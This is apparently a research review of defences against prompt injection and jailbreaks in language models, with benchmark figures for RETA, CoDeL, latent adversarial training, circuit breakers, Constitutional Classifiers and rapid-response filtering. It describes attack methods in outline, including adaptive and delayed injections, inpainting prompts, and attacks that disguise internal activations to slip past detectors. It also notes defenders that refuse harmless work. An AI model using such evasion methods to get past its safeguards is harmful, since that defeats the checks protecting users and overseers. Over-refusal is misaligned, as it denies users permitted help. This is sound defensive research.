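*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how collapse affects a defender. It first tests seven existing defences on AgentDojo, the benchmark for tool-using models, and records the success rates of the best fixed attack and the best adaptive attack against each. With Qwen3-4B as the underlying model, the average success rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. With Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

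Part of this 20-point gap comes from the choice of cases rather than from adaptation, though the rest is still considerable. The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases, but the adaptive attacks ran on only 40, chosen because the undefended model had already failed on them under some simple attack. The best attack's success rate also rose by 11 points against undefended Qwen3-4B, which had no defence to adapt to.

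He and colleagues then tried to fix this by training an attacker with reinforcement learning, adding its successful attacks to a set of fixed ones, and training a defender on both. Most of the attacker's examples used just two templates. The success rate of one family of fixed attacks absent from the training data rose from 25.7% to 30.7%, and an evolutionary search still succeeded in 40% of cases.

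The training reduced average attack success across five held-out families from 33.3% to 19.6%. But two of these families used the templates the attacker had settled on, which probably explains much of the improvement. The rise on the other family was small enough to be chance.

### How RETA measures a new strategy

RETA, the defence that He and colleagues developed, rewards the attacker for strategies that a "dictionary" of known strategies explains poorly. It calculates the reward in five steps:

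1. A language model describes how the injection tries to make the defender treat the attacker's task as part of its work.
2. An embedding model turns this description into a list of numbers, x.
3. An algorithm approximates x by combining as few of the dictionary's 32 basic strategies as it can.
4. Another language model reads the descriptions of the five basic strategies with the largest weights and rates how fully they explain the new one, from 1 (barely) to 5 (completely).
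5. The reward is 1 − (rating − 1)/4.

A familiar strategy with a rating of 5 therefore earns nothing, while one with a rating of 2 earns 0.75. The third step solves

min over z of ½‖x − Vz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the columns of V represent the basic strategies and z contains their weights. The first term measures how badly the combination fits x. The second adds up the sizes of the weights, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets how strongly it does so. Reworded copies of an attack end up with similar weights, while an attack that mixes two strategies can draw on both.

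The dictionary starts with strategies from simple known attacks. Every 50 training steps, the developers rebuild it to include successful attacks rated 1 or 2. A strategy that was new in one period then gets a smaller reward in the next, so the attacker has to keep finding new ones. A separate reward for success carries more weight, because otherwise the attacker could get high rewards for strange attacks that never work.

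He and colleagues tested the reward by running the attacker with and without it. They trained a new defender on the attacks from each 50-step period and tested it on a held-out family of fixed attacks.

| | Share explained by known strategies, first to last period | Success of held-back attacks, first to last period |
|---|---|---|
| Without the variety reward | 0.80 to 0.86 | 20% to 25% |
| With the variety reward | 0.78 to 0.66 | 50% to 20% |

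The reward clearly changed the attacks, but whether it helped the defender is less clear. The last defender trained with the reward did only five points better than the last one trained without it, and no better than the first one trained without it, so the large fall from 50% may mostly be a recovery from a bad start.

### Training RETA's defender

RETA trains its attacker against a frozen, undefended model and saves every successful attack. It then trains the defender on this collection. Because the two are not co-trained, the attacker never adapts to the defender's progress.

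The defender first learns from worked examples in which it completes the user's task and ignores the injection. Reinforcement learning then gives it one reward for not carrying out the attacker's task, another for completing the user's task, and a smaller one for sound reasoning. To earn the full reasoning reward, the defender must point out any text that tries to divert it and show that its next action follows from the user's request alone. The user's request is a more stable guide than the wording of the injection, because an attacker can keep rewording the injection but cannot change the request.

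He et al. trained on tasks involving shopping, GitHub and daily life, then tested on banking, travel, office work and Slack. The table shows averages over six adaptive attacks.

| Defence | Attack success, Qwen3-4B | User's task completed, Qwen3-4B | Attack success, Llama-3.1-8B | User's task completed, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 57.5% | 14.2% | 47.1% |
| Meta SecAlign | 12.5% | 69.2% | 5.0% | 47.9% |
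| RETA | 2.92% | 55.8% | 3.75% | 49.2% |

No single attack reached a 10% success rate against RETA, but on Qwen3-4B RETA completed fewer of the users' tasks than Meta SecAlign did. It sometimes refused to use information from a document even when the user's task needed that information. In some successful attacks, the defender correctly described the injection as untrustworthy but still followed it.

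Each adaptive attack ran on the same kind of 40-case set, so the averages come from 240 tests per model. RETA failed 7 of these on Qwen3-4B. On Llama-3.1-8B, RETA failed 9 and Meta SecAlign failed 12, a difference too small to mean much.

Three of the six attacks trained a new attacker model for each case, the kind of test the main co-training papers lacked. But these attackers had only 80 to 260 queries each and succeeded in 18% to 35% of cases against undefended Qwen3-4B. Their near-total failure against RETA is therefore weak evidence of RETA's robustness.

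The evolutionary search, which uses a MAP-Elites archive, was a better test. It beat undefended Qwen3-4B in 57.5% of cases and RETA in 7.5%, or 3 out of 40. The 95% interval for the RETA result extends to about 20%, and a larger search might have found more successful attacks.

### Variety or reasoning?

He and colleagues also trained simpler versions of the Qwen3-4B defender. The table shows how often attacks succeeded against each.

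| Training | Held-back fixed attacks | Evolutionary search |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples, including the narrow attacker's attacks | 19.6% | 40.0% |
| The same, with reasoning about the user's task | 4.2% | 27.5% |
| Reinforcement learning on fixed attacks | 26.0% | 50.0% |
| Reinforcement learning on RETA's collected attacks | 4.2% | 17.5% |
| Full RETA | 2.9% | 7.5% |

Reasoning helped even when the training attacks were narrow. It stopped the evolutionary search in 5 more of the 40 cases, and it helped much more against fixed attacks. Replacing the fixed training attacks with RETA's collection stopped the search in 13 more cases, so the choice of training attacks seems to matter at least as much as reasoning. The final step lowered the attack success rate from 17.5% to 7.5%, a difference of only 4 cases, and it changed the reward design as well as adding reasoning.

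The figures for fixed attacks need some caution. The second and fourth rows describe different defenders but have identical results to three digits, both for attack success and for tasks completed under attack. This could be a coincidence or a copying error. The results for the evolutionary search differ between the two rows, so that comparison does not have this problem.

Even if the figures are all correct, the comparison between fixed and collected attacks does not isolate the effect of variety. The fixed training attacks had beaten the undefended model only 6% to 17% of the time, whereas every attack in RETA's collection had succeeded. The defender therefore trained on attacks that were both stronger and more varied. To measure that effect, the developers would have had to train another defender in the same way on attacks collected without the dictionary reward.

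### CoDeL's search for delayed attacks

*CoDeL* searches for attacks that beat the current defender, trains the defender on them, and repeats. It reports that existing defences failed more often when injections were rewritten to look like part of a normal workflow, so its search is designed to favour attacks that take effect late.

The search organises attacks as a tree. The first level is the round of the task at which the injection appears, the second is the attack method, and the third is the text itself. It starts with 20 hand-made patterns, and a language model proposes new methods and texts. At each level, the search follows the branch with the highest score:

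score = (successes / tries) × average delay + C·√(ln(parent's tries) / tries)

The delay is the number of rounds between the injection and the defender's first step towards the attacker's goal, divided by the length of the task. The second term favours branches that the search has rarely tried, and C sets how much this matters. A branch that has succeeded in 8 of 10 tries with an average delay of 0.1 has a first term of 0.08. Another branch that has succeeded in only 3 of 10 tries, but with a delay of 0.5, gets 0.15 and takes priority.

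The records of successes carry over between training rounds. As the defender learns to resist a branch, that branch's success rate falls and the search moves to other branches. CoDeL produces variety without explicitly rewarding it, by trying neglected branches, refusing duplicate methods, and abandoning attacks that have stopped working.

The defender starts with worked examples and then switches to reinforcement learning, with ordinary tasks making up a quarter of its training prompts. At each step it gains 2 points for resisting an injection and loses 8 for obeying it. It also gains 1.2 points for making progress on the user's task and loses 2.5 for wasting the step. (There are smaller penalties for unclear answers and bad formatting.)

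These numbers determine how suspicious the defender should be. Acting on harmless text earns 3.2 points, acting on an injection costs 10.5, and stopping costs 0.5 either way. If p is the probability of an attack, stopping becomes the better choice when

3.2(1 − p) − 10.5p < −0.5, so p > 0.27

A harsher penalty for obeying would lower this threshold and make the defender refuse harmless work more often. Training also gives extra weight to attacks with long delays.

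### What the search added

On AgentDojo with Qwen2.5-7B, CoDeL reduced the attack success rate from 0.364 to 0.042. The table includes simpler versions of CoDeL and a copy of RETA that CoDeL's developers retrained on their own data.

| Defence | Attack success | User's task completed under attack | Task completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.364 | 0.432 | 0.632 |
| Meta SecAlign | 0.068 | 0.602 | 0.456 |
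| RETA, retrained | 0.119 | 0.517 | 0.618 |
| CoDeL with fixed attacks | 0.097 | 0.762 | 0.704 |
| CoDeL without delay in the search | 0.070 | 0.806 | 0.752 |
| Full CoDeL | 0.042 | 0.831 | 0.779 |

Most of the fall in attack success happened even with fixed training attacks. Adding the search lowered attack success further, from 0.097 to 0.042. This comparison probably understates the search's value, because the fixed training attacks came from the same benchmark as the test, and the developers did not report how the simpler versions performed against adaptive attacks.

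The defender also became better at tasks without attacks, so it had learned more about the environment in general. On Llama-3.1-8B, CoDeL reduced attack success from 0.189 to 0.051, but Meta SecAlign did better on this measure, at 0.025.

In separate runs, the developers froze one side at a time. With the defender frozen, the search raised attack success from 0.273 to 0.662, but only to 0.510 when it ignored delay, so rewarding delay led it to stronger attacks. When both sides kept learning, attack success fell from 0.294 to 0.032 over ten rounds. This search was therefore running out of successful attacks, though a different search might still find some.

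### How new were CoDeL's tests?

The developers then tested the defender, without retraining it, on two sets of adaptive attacks, AutoDojo and ASPI. The attack success rate was 0.081 on AutoDojo and 0.124 on ASPI, compared with 0.189 and 0.175 for Meta SecAlign.

But both sets extend AgentDojo, the environment in which CoDeL trained. The defender had already been trained on its tools, the usual form of its documents, and perhaps some of the user tasks. The results are good evidence of resistance to new injections in a known environment, but weaker evidence about an assistant with different tools. RETA's test on new kinds of task was more demanding in this respect.

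A third test set, LatentDojo, contains 132 delayed attacks. Attacks succeeded least often against CoDeL at every length of delay, while the success rate against PIGuard rose from 0.263 to 0.421 as the delay grew. CoDeL was not trained on these attacks, but they came from the same search method as its training attacks, run against a frozen defender, so they are closer to new instances of a known attack than to a new family.

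### Does variety itself explain the results?

The evidence does not yet show that variety causes defenders to generalise. Bullwinkel and colleagues only suggest that a narrow attacker may explain their defender's weakness on unfamiliar jailbreaks. RETA's comparison with and without the variety reward is the most direct test, but its results are ambiguous. In CoDeL, replacing fixed attacks with the search changed the attacks' variety, but also their strength and their fit to the current defender.

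A cleaner experiment would use two training sets of the same size, one drawn from a few strategies and the other from many. The attacks in both would succeed equally often against the undefended model. Researchers would train a copy of the same defender on each set, then train new attackers against each copy.

Variety probably makes a difference, but more of it may not always be better. A developer limited to 1,000 attacks can include 100 examples of each of 10 strategies, or two examples of each of 500. If the defender needs dozens of examples to learn each strategy, the more varied set could leave it weaker against all of them.

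## Can a defence be trained to resist attacks it has never seen?

Several training methods give a model some protection against attacks missing from its training data. These methods target what many attacks have in common, such as the internal states the attacks produce in the model or the harmful answers they lead to. Language models trained in these ways resist many standard jailbreaks, but one type of attack that was new to them succeeded about 90% of the time against three of the best-known methods. Filters trained from written rules have done better, withstanding thousands of hours of attempts by people to find a jailbreak that works on almost any question.

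### Moving the attack inside the model

A neural network turns its input into a series of internal states, one per layer, before it produces an answer. Latent adversarial training leaves the input alone and disturbs one of these states. The objective, as Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) give it in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, is in essence

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(g(f(x) + δ), y) ]

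Here f is the part of the defender before the chosen layer, so f(x) is the internal state that the input x produces. The rest of the defender, g, turns that state into an answer, and θ contains the parameters of both parts. The attacker adds a disturbance δ of size at most ε to f(x), whereas ordinary adversarial training adds it to x.

Latent training might generalise to unseen attacks because many different inputs can lead to similar internal states. Suppose 1,000 differently worded attacks all push a model towards the same state. Training on text would require examples of some of those wordings, and the model might learn to resist only the ones it saw. Latent training can work on the state directly, without examples of any of them.

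Casper and colleagues fine-tuned an image classifier and then attacked it with 18 methods not used in its training. Latent training consistently gave the best combinations of ordinary accuracy and robustness. Ordinary adversarial training on small pixel changes made most versions of the classifier more vulnerable to these attacks. With a text classifier and human-written attacks, however, the advantage of latent training was only about 1%.

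The method is also hard to set up because results depend heavily on which layer the attacker disturbs. Casper and colleagues chose the layer by trying several and comparing accuracy and robustness. If they measured robustness on the held-out attacks, their results somewhat overstate how well the defence resists unseen attacks. In some set-ups, latent training even strengthened a backdoor in a language model.

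Perceptual adversarial training, which Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi proposed for images in 2020, had the same aim. It still alters the picture, but it limits how different the result looks instead of how much each pixel may change. It estimates this difference from a neural network's internal activations. The limit allows many kinds of change, such as slight shifts in colour or shape, so the classifier can learn to resist kinds that the developers never listed. However, the protection does not cover changes that people barely notice if the estimated difference is large.

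### Why this costs less than searching over text

The earliest place to disturb a language model is its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens as they enter the network. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) trained models against attacks on these embeddings.

Searching over text is slow, partly because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^90 different 20-token suffixes. Embeddings, unlike tokens, can change by any small amount, so an attack can follow the gradient, as attacks on images do.

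Xhonneux and colleagues compared their method, which trains on embedding attacks, with R2D2, which trains a model on suffixes from a gradient-based search. One R2D2 attack runs the model 2,565 times to compute outputs and 5 times to compute gradients, while an embedding attack runs it 10 times for each. R2D2 therefore needs about 128 times as much computation per attack, and 299 times as much over the whole of training.

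Training on disturbed embeddings helped against real prompts, which was not obvious beforehand because nobody can type a disturbed embedding into a chatbot. PAIR, the attack in which a language model revises prompts, succeeded 10% of the time against the embedding-trained version of Zephyr-7B and 40% of the time against the R2D2 version. Fine-tuning another model on the same kind of data without disturbances did not make it more robust, so the gain came from the disturbances.

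In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) disturbed both the model's embeddings and four deeper layers. Their attacker pushed the model towards a particular harmful answer, whereas the earlier version of latent training only made the correct answer less likely. The table shows the success rates of text attacks on Llama-3-8B, none of which appeared in training.

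| Attack | No extra training | Refusal training | Refusal training with internal disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling (the attacker writes the start of the answer) | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt (a gradient-based search) | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG (another gradient-based search) | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many example conversations, plus GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

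On an older Llama model, this method did about as well as R2D2 or better on almost every measure, with over 700 times fewer model runs. But the researchers still found jailbreaks by hand.

Theory partly explains why training with internal disturbances helps models resist text attacks. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) studies a simplified transformer that predicts a number from a list of worked examples, some of which an attacker has altered. It proves an upper limit on the model's error under attack, and this limit falls as the disturbances in training get larger. The attacker makes bounded changes to the last few examples, which is a reasonable stand-in for a harmful suffix, but the result gives little evidence about requests that someone has completely rewritten.

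### What internal disturbances miss

Suppose latent training worked perfectly, so that no disturbance of size ε could make the model answer any harmful request x in the training data. A new attack x′ would then be sure to fail only if

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ ε

for one of those requests. A long role-play may produce a state far from that of the plain request it hides. It also has more tokens, and embedding attacks change the tokens already in a prompt without adding any. Raising ε would cover more prompts, but it would also make the model train on more states that no text can produce, and could make it refuse harmless requests whose states lie nearby.

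The phrasing of the training requests also matters. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that most of theirs were blunt commands. Their models, like the R2D2 model, tended to refuse commands and accept the same requests phrased more politely, whether or not the requests were harmful. For example, the R2D2 model refused to tell a story when ordered to but told one when asked nicely. Training on commands with perturbed embeddings apparently teaches a model little about how to handle requests phrased as questions.

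*MixAT* (2025) tested several of these methods on 40 harmful requests, using seven kinds of prompt, and counted how often at least one of the prompts worked. The table shows success rates against Zephyr-7B. The paraphrases come from PAP, which rewrites a request using persuasion strategies.

| What the model trained on | GCG suffixes | Paraphrases | At least one of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 85% | 87.5% | 100% |
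| GCG suffixes (R2D2) | 0% | 65% | 77.5% |
| Paraphrases | 55% | 2.5% | 77.5% |
| Disturbed embeddings | 5% | 40% | 70% |
| Disturbed deeper layers | 45% | 62.5% | 97.5% |
| Paraphrases with disturbed embeddings (MixAT) | 12.5% | 0% | 15% |

Training on suffixes gave little protection against paraphrases, and vice versa. Training on disturbed embeddings did somewhat better across the two, but an attacker with all seven options still succeeded on 70% of requests. A second version of latent training lowered this to 52.5%, but it also reduced the model's score on MMLU, a four-choice knowledge test, to 22.9%, which is no better than guessing. Latent training worked better on Llama-3-8B, where the version its developers released lowered the attack success rate from 90% to 40%.

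MixAT paraphrases a request and then perturbs the paraphrase's embeddings, so its perturbations start from points that the other methods may never reach. The 15% is 6 requests out of 40, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 30%.

### An attack that starts from the answer

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, then tried a different kind of attack, called inpainting. It uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere, whereas an ordinary language model writes from left to right. Given the opening of a harmful answer, the diffusion model can therefore produce prompts that would naturally lead to that answer. The attack isn't designed around a weakness in a particular defender, and its prompts often work on several models.

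The table shows results for Llama-3-8B on 100 harmful requests. "Best-of-N" tries many random variations of a prompt. The last column shows how often each model answered the harmless XSTest prompts.

| Defence | GCG | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 99% | 98% | 66.0% |
| Disturbed embeddings | 4% | 0% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Disturbed deeper layers | 9% | 0% | 94% | 44.4% |
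| Circuit breakers | 3% | 56% | 92% | 67.2% |
| MixAT with GCG | 4% | 2% | 77% | 45.6% |
| DAT | 8% | 0% | 32% | 46.4% |

The four earlier defences almost stopped GCG but did little against inpainting, even though nobody had optimised the inpainting prompts against them. A freshly trained attacker could presumably do at least as well. (The circuit-breaker model, described below, had XSTest prompts in its training data, so its score in the last column is not a fair comparison.)

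DAT, the defence Hu and colleagues developed, uses the diffusion model to generate 1,000 prompts for each harmful behaviour, keeps the 16 that work best, and perturbs their embeddings during training. The same generator produced the attack behind the 32% figure, so that attack was not unseen. DAT's low attack success rates against GCG and Best-of-N are better evidence of generalisation, although plain embedding training did just as well against those attacks.

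Best-of-N succeeded 88% of the time against training on the generated prompts without the disturbances. DAT's generated prompts therefore seem to help against natural wording, and its disturbed embeddings against small optimised or random changes.

The DAT experiments also measured sample efficiency directly. As the number of generated training prompts per behaviour rose from 1 to 16, the success rate of inpainting fell from 54% to 22%. (The 22% differs from the 32% in the table because it comes from a separate experiment.) The quality of the prompts mattered even more. After training on the 16 least effective prompts for each behaviour, inpainting succeeded 61% of the time, more often than after training on one good prompt.

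Hu and colleagues also proved a guarantee:

|R_natural − R_generated| ≤ 2Mε

R_natural is the defender's average loss on natural prompts that lead to harmful answers, when each prompt is disturbed in the way that most increases the loss. R_generated is the same average on the diffusion model's prompts. M is the largest possible loss, and ε is now the average distance between the two distributions of prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1. If ε is 0.3, the two averages can differ by as much as 0.6M, so the generator has to be very accurate for the guarantee to be useful. The guarantee also covers only the average loss, and an attacker can choose the rare prompts on which the loss is highest.

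### Giving hard examples more weight

A developer can also get more from the same examples by training mostly on the ones that the model handles worst. WARDEN, from Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, gives each attacked example a weight in proportion to

exp(loss / τ)

where τ controls how strongly the training concentrates on difficult cases. Suppose one example has a loss of 1 and another has a loss of 3. With τ = 10, they get 45% and 55% of the weight, which is close to an ordinary average. With τ = 1, they get 12% and 88%. WARDEN adjusts τ during training.

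When the researchers added these weights to one of the embedding methods, the average success rate of four kinds of attack on Mistral-7B fell from 44% to 21%. On Llama-3-8B, one version reduced the rate to 0%, but it answered only 65% of a set of simple harmless requests. Both results come from tests with direct requests, human-written jailbreaks and two standard automated attacks, so they don't show whether the weights help against attacks like inpainting.

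### Redirecting harmful representations

Circuit breakers don't require any attacks in training. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, reasoned that an attack may take any form, but the model still has to represent the harmful content in order to write it. They collected harmful texts, recorded the internal states that the original model produced while processing them, and trained a copy whose states would point elsewhere. The loss is

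a · max(0, cos(r_new, r_old)) + b · ‖r_new − r_old‖

where r_old is the original model's internal state and r_new is the copy's. The first term applies to harmful texts. The cosine is 1 when two states point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, so this term pushes the copy's state away from the original direction until the two have nothing in common. The second term applies to ordinary texts and keeps the copy's state close to the original. If training works, a model that starts to write something harmful soon loses the thread and produces nonsense or a refusal.

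The approach depends on a good set of harmful outputs instead of a good set of attacks. A good set of outputs looks easier to collect, since a thousand jailbreaks may all be attempts to get the same answer. A long answer also gives the defence many chances to interrupt it.

In the first results, the average success rate over ten tests fell from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral-7B, compared with 31.7% for a model trained with R2D2. On Llama-3-8B it fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, with almost no loss of general ability. The tests included nine kinds of attack, among them attacks on the embeddings and on the internal states.

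Within weeks, Schwinn and Geisler made a few simple changes to the embedding attack and broke the models every time (*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, 2024). This attack requires control of the model's embeddings, so it can't be used against a chatbot that accepts only text. But text attacks later succeeded too. The reinforcement learning attacker that Nasr and colleagues trained reached a 100% success rate, and inpainting reached 92% without adapting to the defence.

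The weak point is probably the assumption that harmful answers always come from the same representations. Training moves the model away from the states its developers recorded, but other states may lead to the same text. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) cites work by Bailey and colleagues that supports this explanation. They optimised attacks to produce both a harmful answer and internal activations that look like those of a harmless conversation. These attacks consistently got past leading defences that rely on internal representations.

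Detectors that read a model's internal states have the same problem. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) attacked a detector that compares these states with those of a typical refusal. Their attacks both jailbroke the model and escaped detection 78% of the time on Llama 2 and 90% on Vicuna.

Their own detector needs no examples of jailbreaks. At each layer of the model, it records how close a prompt is to harmless prompts. A jailbreak tends to start near harmful requests and move towards harmless ones, so its path looks unusual even if its final position does not. Under an adaptive attack on Vicuna, the detector still caught 85% of jailbreaks, far more than the earlier detector. But the same people designed the defence and the attack, and outside researchers have often beaten defences that passed such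 tests.

### Training from written rules

Constitutional Classifiers are filters that Anthropic trained to screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, generated the training data from a "constitution", a list of rules in plain language:

1. The developers list what the model may and may not discuss. Explaining school chemistry is allowed, for example, while helping someone acquire restricted chemicals is not.
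2. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers for every category on the list.
3. Further processing translates and paraphrases these texts and combines them with known jailbreak techniques.
4. A language model reads descriptions of known jailbreaks and invents new ones.
5. The developers train one classifier on inputs and another on outputs, adding many harmless texts to limit false alarms.

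The output classifier gives the best reason to expect generalisation, because it can look for the forbidden information that any useful answer must contain, whatever trick the prompt uses. An attacker could hide that information by asking for the answer in code, so the developers trained the input classifier to block prompts that try to set up a code. The output classifier scores the answer after every token and can stop it midway. If a new kind of danger appears, the developers can add a rule and generate new training data without waiting for real attacks.

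Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works on almost any question in a dangerous field. The attackers had to get answers to ten questions, and spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (90% interval about 3,200 to 7,400). Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unprotected model would give, and nobody got more than six with detail similar to the unprotected model's.

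This was a much harder test than a fixed list of attacks, but it doesn't show that the filter stops every attack. An attacker who needs only one detailed answer would have more than enough with six. Anthropic chose this standard because it was most worried about people without expertise who would need reliable help with many steps. A defence can also fail even when its trained part works. One submission looked like a universal jailbreak until the researchers traced it to a software fault, which had let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged an answer.

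The prototype also refused far too many harmless requests to be practical. Sharma and colleagues then built an improved version and tested it automatically on jailbreaks held back from training. The protected model refused more than 95% of them, compared with 14% without the classifiers. On real traffic, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the system took 23.7% more computation. These increases are modest, but they were measured on the improved version, not on the prototype that human attackers tested.

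*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes Anthropic's successor system, designed to be efficient enough for everyday use. It includes classifiers that assess whole exchanges, a two-stage design, and probes, which are small classifiers that read the chatbot's internal activations. A two-stage filter can save computation by running a light check on everything and a heavier one only on suspicious cases. Probes need little extra computation because the chatbot has already computed the activations. Attackers can learn to disguise activations, as the tests above showed, but this is harder for outsiders without access to the model's internals. HackerOne's testers, the British and American government institutes for AI testing, and the research organisation FAR.AI all attacked versions of the system.

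### Reasoning about the attack

A model can also learn to work out the purpose of a prompt before it responds. In deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2024, a model learns written safety rules and reasons about how they apply to each request. Like the user's task in RETA, these rules stay the same when attacks change. OpenAI also reported in 2025 that many attacks, though not all kinds, succeeded less often when its reasoning models used more computation per query.

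Pu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface-Level Detection*, trained models to reason about how a jailbreak hides its purpose. They analysed 13 jailbreak techniques and identified 21 basic operations, such as replacing words or translating the text. The model first checks the prompt as a whole. If something seems odd, it looks for these operations, identifies the underlying request, and then decides how to respond.

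This could be very sample-efficient if attacks are combinations of a few reusable parts. With 21 operations there are 1,561 ways to choose up to three, and a model that understands each operation might recognise combinations it has never seen. It could still miss an attack that uses a new operation. Pu and colleagues therefore followed the worked examples with reinforcement learning, giving the model a bonus for identifying operations outside the list. They used a separate reward for sound reasoning, which included matching each operation to something in the prompt, so that the model would not invent operations.

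They tested the result on four types of attack that used other operations. The table shows average success rates for Qwen2.5-7B on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests.

| Training | Average success of the four unseen attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 91.7% |
| Worked examples | 24.6% |
| Worked examples, then ordinary reinforcement learning | 14.9% |
| Worked examples, then reinforcement learning with the bonus | 4.2% |

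The last figure comes from the paper's main results. The corresponding row in its comparison of training methods repeats the numbers for a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, apparently by mistake. The bonus helps by a similar amount whichever numbers are used.

The full method succeeded while reducing refusals on a set of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts from 15.1% to 8.2%. Answers took about 14% longer to generate. Reasoning alone doesn't explain the result. R2D, another defence based on reasoning, let through 29% of the same attacks, while SafeDecoding, which changes how the model chooses its tokens, let through only 10%.

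Generalisation also depended on which attacks the model was trained on. Training on two techniques that hide a request inside a scenario or a piece of code worked especially well against other attacks, including one that hides it inside a function call. Training on PAIR and a technique that reverses the text was less useful. Pu and colleagues suggest that the model generalises when attacks share a deeper similarity, even if they look different.

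All four unseen attacks were existing methods, and Pu and colleagues report no test with an attacker trained against the finished model. Such an attacker could look for operations the model fails to detect, or try to mislead its reasoning. Their tests also covered only single prompts, so an attacker who spreads a request over several harmless-looking messages might avoid the analysis.

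## What can defenders do once a new attack gets through?

Defenders can train on the new attack, watch for the repeated attempts that attackers need, or limit the damage a successful attack can do. In one benchmark, a filter learned to block most attacks of six kinds after training on one example of each kind. But someone has to notice an attack before anyone can patch the system against it, and patches often fail against an attacker who starts again. The strongest guarantees come from ordinary code outside the model, which can stop a dangerous action even when the model follows an injected instruction.

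### Sample efficiency after release

Before release, developers can generate as many training attacks as their resources allow. After release, they may learn of a new attack only from the cases they happen to notice, and it keeps working until they patch the defence. Sample efficiency then means how many observed attacks they need to make a working patch, and how long they take to make it matters just as much.

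Suppose a new jailbreak succeeds 20 times a day and reviewers notice 5% of the successes. On average, they notice the first after one day and 20 successes. If developers can build a patch from that one example and release it three days later, the jailbreak succeeds another 60 times before then, for a total of 80. If the patch needs five examples, the total is 160.

Whether 80 successes are tolerable depends on what each one lets an attacker do. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) considers a developer that takes a month to respond. A month is too slow if a universal jailbreak lets someone cause large-scale harm within days, but it may be fast enough if a novice would need months of help from the model.

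### One example of each attack

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how much a defender can learn from a few observed jailbreaks. Their benchmark uses six published methods, including role-play, coded requests and conversations that approach a forbidden topic gradually. The defended models were GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, each behind a filter that screens prompts. The best of the five defences they tried works as follows:

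1. The defender sees one or more successful examples of each method.
2. A language model summarises the strategy in an example and writes new prompts that apply it to other harmful requests. It makes 1,000 attempts per method.
3. The developers fine-tune the filter, Llama Guard 2, on these variants and an equal number of harmless prompts.
4. They set the filter's threshold so that the system refuses about as often as it did before.

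After the defender saw one example of each attack method, the attack success rate fell by 99.6% on new attacks of the same kinds and by 93.6% on unseen variants, such as a request in a different code. A defence that wrote text-matching rules reduced the success rate of familiar attacks more than 15-fold, but it lost much more of its advantage on the unseen variants.

Fine-tuning on the observed examples alone left an average attack success rate of 12% across both kinds of test, compared with about 1.3% when the full set of generated variants was included. Using the strongest model to write the variants instead of the weakest cut the success rate by about 40%, though the improvement was uneven across models. Many of the variants were poor, and some had lost the harmful goal altogether, so the filter evidently works despite some bad training data.

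Refusals of ordinary user messages rose only slightly. Peng and colleagues think this is partly because those messages came from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that also supplied the harmless training prompts. False alarms on other kinds of text could be higher, since Shire and Kim's detectors gained little outside the style of their new harmless examples.

The researchers also designed the unseen variants, which were closely related to the originals. Peng and colleagues did not test the response against an attacker who knows how it works, and they warn that such an attacker might find ways to exploit it.

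### Noticing the attack

The benchmark assumes that developers can recognise a harmful answer after the model has sent it. This is easier than stopping the answer in time, since a slow check or a human reviewer can do it, but it still takes work. For *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), researchers searched WildChat for hidden jailbreaks by generating an answer to each prompt and checking it automatically for toxic content. They then read all 1,200 flagged prompts and found 54 jailbreaks. The search would have missed any jailbreak whose answer passed the check.

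The same project retrained a detector every week on the detector's own labels, without new human ones. This reduced the share of jailbreaks it missed from 4% to 0.3%, with false alarms on 0.1% of harmless prompts. The method works because most jailbreaks change gradually, so last week's detector can usually recognise this week's versions. It would do poorly if a completely new technique appeared.

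To catch new techniques, the researchers added a second test based on how a prompt affects the model. The test combines the user's text with requests that the model normally refuses. If the model starts to answer them, the text is probably a jailbreak, even if it looks unfamiliar. This test missed more jailbreaks overall than the retrained detector but caught some that the detector had missed.

*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) instead flags prompts that look unlike its training data. In tests with ten existing jailbreak methods, it identified 96% of such prompts and learned to block each method completely after a median of two updates. Llama Guard needed about twice as many. The jailbreak methods did not change in response to the updates, so the test measures how fast a filter learns to block a known attack.

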